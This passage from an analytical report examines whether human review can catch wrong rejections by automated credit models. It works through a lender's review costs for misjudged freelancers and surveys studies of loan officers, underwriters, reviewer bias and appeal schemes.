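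Random samples can reveal problems that nobody thought of, and no other method on the list shows how often the lender's rejections are wrong in general. If the lender reviewed 50 of the 1,000 rejections, it would find 2.5 of the freelancers on average and would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one. The sample would probably not include the technician himself. It would also give only a rough idea of the error rate. If three of the 50 rejections were mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. But a reviewer who noticed that all three applicants were freelancers could look for others, and the lender could then add a trigger or change the model.

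Review on request can bring in facts missing from the lender's data, but only for applicants who know they have the right to ask and use it. A lender that must offer such reviews can also use a trigger or a sample to select rejections for review when applicants don't ask.

### What the reviews cost

Suppose each review costs 40 euros, which is probably low for one that includes tax assessments and bank statements. Suppose also that reviewers approve all 50 freelancers they see and nobody else. At a default rate of 11%, each of those loans earns the lender 52 euros on average.

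| Rejections reviewed | Cost | Profit from new loans | Result for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | €40,000 | €2,600 | −€37,400 |
| The 50 freelancers and 100 others | €6,000 | €2,600 | −€3,400 |
| A random 50 | €2,000 | €130 | −€1,870 |
| Only the 50 freelancers | €2,000 | €2,600 | +€600 |

Only the last option makes money, and it earns just 12 euros per review. It also requires a trigger that selects the 50 freelancers and almost nobody else. The extra profit of 2,600 euros pays for 65 reviews, so the lender would lose money if the trigger selected more than 15 other applicants.

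A lender that considered only its own profit would therefore review few rejections, and perhaps none. If it knew about the error, it would do better to change the employment input, which would bring in the same 2,600 euros per 1,000 such applicants without paying reviewers. This calculation leaves out the interests of the applicants, since 44 or 45 of the 50 freelancers would have repaid, and some may have needed the money badly. A legislature can decide that those interests are worth more than 40 euros per review, although under Colorado's "commercially reasonable" limit a lender could try to use figures like these to argue against having to review.

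The lender would do better if the wrongly rejected applicants were safer borrowers. If their true default rate were 5%, it would earn an average of 460 euros from each, and reviewing the 50 freelancers and 100 others would bring in 17,000 euros after costs. Reviewing all 1,000 would still lose 17,000 euros.

The assumption that reviewers never make mistakes is very generous. If they missed 12 of the 50 freelancers, the only profitable option in the table would lose money. A wrong approval would cost even more, because the other 950 applicants default at a rate of 31%. Each one approved by mistake would cost the lender an average of 1,308 euros, more than twice what it could gain from reviewing the freelancers perfectly.

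## What happens when humans review automated credit decisions

Human reviewers make mistakes, and studies disagree about whether they correct more errors than they add. People tend to improve on a model when they know something it doesn't. They do worse when prejudice, tiredness or a bonus influences them. Most of the studies looked at people making the original decision, which is a different task from reconsidering a rejection like the technician's.

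### Information that the model lacks

The clearest evidence that human judgement can help comes from a randomised trial with trade creditors, companies that let their business customers pay later. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with Credit2B, a company whose model gives each customer a risk score and a recommended credit limit. In November 2018, they gave a random half of 428 lenders a slider to raise or lower that limit, and told them to use it to apply their expertise and private information. The other lenders saw only the model's figure, although many of them could already depart from it to some extent.

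Over the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13% more among the lenders with the slider. The improvement came from customers that were private firms without social media accounts, about which little public information existed. For listed firms, and for private firms that did use social media, the model did just as well without the slider. Lenders also made larger changes when they raised a limit than when they lowered one, which suggests they mainly used their knowledge to find customers the model had undervalued.

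The slider did not help everywhere. Where several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment results, perhaps because they accepted more risk to win business. Their total orders rose by 68% more than the control group's. The published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), also reports stronger effects in competitive markets.

The credit in this trial was quite different from a consumer loan. The lenders already dealt with these customers regularly, they charged no interest, and a "default" could be a payment only a few days late. Costello and colleagues also could not observe refusals directly.

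Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese lender to small business owners that comes closer to the technician's case. The company fully automated its decisions in 2021 but brought loan officers back in mid-2023, partly because a new 24% cap on its interest rates limited how far the model could offset high risk with high rates. The model now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend and on what terms. A randomly assigned officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the decision.

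The officers overrode the model on a large scale. Of the 18,490 loans in the study, all approved in 2024, the model had recommended rejecting 60.9%. The average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, slightly less than the 13,377 yuan that Chen and colleagues estimate for the model's terms. The officers did better than the model on 52% of the loans, but very badly on a few. (The paper's introduction calls their average contribution positive, but its tables show a loss of about 0.5% of the amount lent.)

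These averages do not show whether overriding the rejections was worthwhile. If the company had followed the model, a rejected applicant would have received no loan and the company would have earned nothing. But Chen and colleagues compare the officer's loan with a hypothetical one on the terms the model would have set. An officer who approved a good applicant the model had rejected, but charged less than the model's rate, could therefore appear to have cost the company money.

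Officers did better relative to the model when their notes were long, recorded that relatives would help with repayment, or explained a lawsuit. One officer noted that a client with a pending legal case was the plaintiff. Like the technician's four months in his current job, the lawsuit was recorded accurately but meant something different once explained. Notes explaining lawsuits or recording relatives' support also helped more when officers overrode a rejection than when they agreed with an approval.

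Medical research has found something similar. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did. A loan reviewer may therefore need to see the eleven contracts, as well as the 30% and the 97%, to do better than the model.

### Incentives, difficult cases and fatigue

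Chen and colleagues also measured when officers did worse. The table shows their estimates converted to profit relative to the model, in yuan per 100 yuan lent.

| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's result |
|---|---|
| Relatives would support the borrower | +0.86 |
| The officer explained a lawsuit | +0.60 |
| The officer wrote long comments | +0.52 |
| The borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.39 |
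| The officer and the borrower came from the same town | −1.05 |
| The officer was behind colleagues in approvals | −0.70 |
| The officer had little experience of the industry | −0.68 |
| The officer decided in the last working hour on a Friday | −0.63 |
| The officer decided in the half hour before dinner | −0.37 |

These are associations, and the effects of Fridays and dinner time became too uncertain to rely on when Chen and colleagues included all the factors at once. Other loans had the most important effect, and working out how several debts interact is a calculation better suited to a machine than to an officer.

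In July 2024 the company changed how it evaluated its officers, giving the default rate of their loans as much weight as the number they approved. Explanations and family support then added more value, and shared home towns did less harm. But officers did even worse with difficult cases and when they were likely to be tired. The new incentives may have made officers more careful without giving them more time.

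The Chinese officers had approval targets and were sometimes too lenient. The technician's reviewer may face the opposite incentive, since someone who hears only about bad loans is likely to be too strict.

Automated underwriting outperformed human underwriters in an experiment in the United States. A major car lender introduced an automated system in 2013 and randomly assigned about 2 million applications either to it or to human underwriters. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared the roughly 140,000 loans that resulted. The loans underwritten by the automated system earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often. The human underwriters also charged interest rates that were 0.44 percentage points lower.

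Part of the difference probably arose because underwriters wanted to win business. The lender had stricter conditions for high-risk borrowers whose loans exceeded 125% of the car's value, so underwriters could make competitive offers to risky borrowers just below that limit. In this range, the default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for the underwriters' loans.

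In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen and colleagues report that people and machines had similar results on simple, low-risk loans, but that human results became much worse as loans became riskier and more complex.

However, "complex" here means that default was hard to predict, for example because the borrower had a low credit score and high debts. By that measure, anyone with a 30% probability of default is a harder case than someone at 5%, whatever their work history. The measure does not identify people whose records are misleading. The underwriters were also making a first decision, not considering an applicant's reply to a rejection, and the results cover only loans that were made.

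Liu compared loan officers with a machine-learning rule, using more than 30,000 loans from another Chinese small business lender. According to Chen and colleagues, the rule did better because officers used fewer of the available figures and gave too much weight to the most striking ones. In the technician's file, the most striking figure is probably the eighteen-month gap. A reviewer could correct the model's mistake about the four months and still reject him because of the gap.

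### Following the model too much or too little

Human review cannot work if reviewers simply accept the model's output, but reviewers can also ignore a good model. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested for both problems in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023.

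In a first stage, 528 members of the public played the applicants. In the lending version, each received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return to the lender. On average, they returned 108. The researchers trained a "fair" model to predict good borrowers from age, education, income and an interview score, and a "generic" model that also used gender and nationality. They trained a similar pair of models for hiring, where applicants had to add up numbers.

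The professionals then chose between two applicants twelve times. Some decided alone, and others saw one model's grades. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed. Those who saw the generic model's grades also read a warning that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, since the professionals followed the generic model as much as the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore see the main problem as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use a model's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. The models may have looked better than they would in practice because the researchers had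 trained them on the same 528 people.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to predict whether borrowers would repay loans and whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release. Seeing a risk score made the participants' predictions more accurate. But they could not judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. They also showed racial bias in how they used it.

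In a later experiment by Green and Chen with 2,140 participants, a risk score made people more cautious about granting government loans, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. The 30% in the technician's file could therefore make a reviewer stricter even if the reviewer reads everything else. But the participants in both experiments were amateurs, and experienced loan officers might react differently.

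A good model may also make reviewers less attentive. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs with AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and judged them less accurately. A reviewer at the example lender would also see many correct rejections before reaching an application from one of the 50 freelancers.

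Experts do not always defer to algorithms. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on college admissions in which arbitrary differences in an algorithm's predictions hardly affected the decisions of experienced staff. This is reassuring if an applicant's score depends on which of several equally good models the institution happened to choose, but it would be less so if staff also ignored useful predictions.

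### Explanations and advice from language models

Showing reviewers the reasons for a recommendation may help them choose when to disagree. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the information systems researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. These evaluators disagreed with the algorithm about as often as those who could not see the factors, but they chose better cases in which to disagree. The most useful disagreements occurred when the factors seemed to contradict each other.

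According to Lu, this reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals, but frequent disagreement made decisions worse. He gives no figures in the interview, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The technician's file might contain such a contradiction, for instance if "four months in current job" raised his default probability while a steady yearly income lowered it. A reviewer who saw both could ask how they fit together, but could not spot the conflict from the 97% alone.

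*1 + 1 > 2?*, by Lu and Zhang, reports an experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made much better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations, and the combination also reduced gender bias. Explanations may help people less when they have nothing to check them against. In an experiment reported in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

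Lenders could also ask a language model to advise the reviewer. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on invented loan applications, job applications and medical cases that differed only in the person's name. Across 7,909 decisions, groups differed consistently only in hiring, where the difference was small and names associated with white men received the lowest scores. But the models decided alone, so the test does not show whether a loan officer would notice bad advice. Because it varied only names, it also would not reveal whether a model misunderstands short contracts.

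### Reviewers' own prejudices

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals without a model favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. Their stated preferences affected their choices to the same extent with either model or with none, so their oversight did not remove the model's bias or entirely replace it with their own.

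Interviews with 13 participants suggest why oversight may not correct an unfair policy. When fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first. They also wanted better guidance on when to override a model and feedback on whether their decisions had been right, which a loan officer usually doesn't get after rejecting a good applicant.

Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found signs of prejudice in real lending. They studied the Paycheck Protection Program, which supported US small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders chose which businesses to serve, but the government guaranteed the loans in full, so lenders had no reason to reject a business over its risk of default.

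Black-owned businesses received 26.5% of the loans made by highly automated online lenders and only 3.3% of those made by small banks. Differences in the businesses' size and location explained much of this gap. An online marketplace that sent about 280,000 applications to lenders almost at random provides a fairer comparison. Black-owned businesses there were 3.9 percentage points less likely than other businesses to get a loan from conventional lenders, but equally likely to get one from automated lenders.

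When some smaller banks automated their processing during the programme, the share of their loans that went to Black-owned businesses rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%, compared with similar banks that did not automate. The effect was larger in areas with more racial hostility, which supports the view that automation reduced the influence of prejudice. However, these systems handled tasks such as checking payrolls and did not predict default, so Howell and colleagues' results provide little evidence about how accurate a credit model is.

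Prejudice may matter less where staff must follow detailed risk rules. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that applicants' observable risk explained most of the racial differences in US mortgage denials. The remaining gap was 1 to 2 percentage points, and other risk factors explained at least part of it. None of these studies looked at attitudes to freelancers, whom discrimination law generally does not protect.

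### How close the studies come to the technician's case

The case at issue combines a confident rejection, an applicant whose record misleads the model, and a reviewer with new evidence.

| Study | Confident rejection | Unusual applicant | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | No, a choice between two people | No | No |
| Green and Chen | No, predictions with a risk score | No | No |
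| Costello and colleagues | No, changes to credit limits | Partly, firms with little public data | Yes, from earlier dealings |
| Chen and colleagues | Rejections, but of unknown confidence | Partly, small business owners | Yes, from an interview |
| Jansen and colleagues | No, a person or a machine decided | Partly, hard-to-predict borrowers | No |
| Howell and colleagues | No, loans without credit risk | No | No |
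| Lu's 2026 experiment | Recommendations of unknown confidence | Partly, cases with contradictory factors | No, only the model's reasons |

Jansen and colleagues' results are the best reason to doubt that a person would judge the same file better than an automated system. A person who can find new information might still do better, and the best evidence for this comes from Costello and Chen. But neither Costello nor Chen studied people who appealed after a rejection, and these applicants have an obvious reason to present their circumstances favourably.

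A lender could test the technician's case directly by approving the 50 freelancers and waiting to see how many default. At a true default rate of 11%, five or six of them should default, and at 30% about fifteen. If the lender concluded that the model was wrong whenever there were fewer than ten defaults, it would be mistaken about 4% of the time at either rate. To test its reviewers as well as the model, the lender would also have to lend to some people the reviewers had turned down, which few lenders would do voluntarily.

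### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and used this kind of evidence to argue that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies can legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can justify adopting a bad system on the grounds that a human will catch its errors, and then blame that person when errors get through.

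Suppose ten of the example lender's 50 wrongly rejected freelancers ask for a review, and an excellent reviewer approves all ten. The lender could truthfully report that it had corrected every mistake anyone complained about, even though the other 40 still had no loan and it had not changed the employment field.

Green would require a government agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then examine the plan and reject it. A private lender does not answer to voters, but a financial regulator could demand the same evidence.

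Some researchers share Green's doubts but want to test oversight before giving up on it. In a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show it fails to prevent harm or increases it. The Parliament Magazine's article calls for the AI Act to make such tests compulsory, and notes that people do sometimes correct an algorithm's errors.

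One example is *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020), which studied child welfare staff in a Pennsylvania county who decided which reports of neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made their software show some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family, much as a reviewer with the technician's contracts would have information the model lacked.

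A case study by the Berlin research institute HIIG takes a more favourable view of human judgement in lending, describing it as indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. But the technician's case is not ambiguous according to the lender's system, so someone has to question the 97% figure before anyone will treat the case as ambiguous.

These replies weaken Green's first argument more than his second. Much of his evidence concerns people who help with or supervise decisions, often without new facts, so it may not apply when an applicant returns with documents. But even excellent reviewers can make a bad model look acceptable if the lender never uses their findings to improve it. Abolishing the reviews would not solve this, since the lender could keep the model, and the ten successful freelancers would lose their loans too.

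### How often applicants ask for a review and succeed

The rights to a review in the EU's consumer credit directive and Colorado's law are too new to have produced useful statistics. Article 18 of the directive does not require lenders to publish how many rejected applicants request a review or how many then get a loan.

Two older schemes for businesses give some idea of what can happen, though they covered all rejections, not only automated ones. In 2011 the largest British banks began to let smaller companies appeal against credit refusals. In the first year, the banks changed their decision in roughly 40% of about 2,200 appeals, according to the scheme's independent reviewer, Russel Griggs. Ireland's Credit Review Office, which examines banks' refusals to lend to small businesses and farms, has found in favour of the borrower in more than half of its cases.

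Businesses with a good case and better documents were probably more likely to appeal, so these figures do not show that 40% or more of all rejections were wrong. In the freelancer example, if 150 of the 1,000 rejected applicants asked for a review, including all 50 freelancers, a perfect reviewer would reverse 33% of the reviewed decisions. If the 150 were a random selection, that share would be only about 5%.

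Complaint figures from ombudsmen can be even harder to interpret. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service publishes the share of complaints it upholds for each type of product, but many loan complaints come from borrowers who say the lender should never have approved the loan. A high share could therefore mean that lenders were too lenient.

To judge a lender's reviews, a regulator would need the number of rejections, review requests and reversals, and later the default rate on loans granted after review. Suppose reviewers at the example lender reversed a third of the decisions. An 11% default rate among those borrowers would mean the reviewers had chosen the right applicants to approve, while a 31% rate would mean they had done no better than approving ordinary rejected applicants at random.
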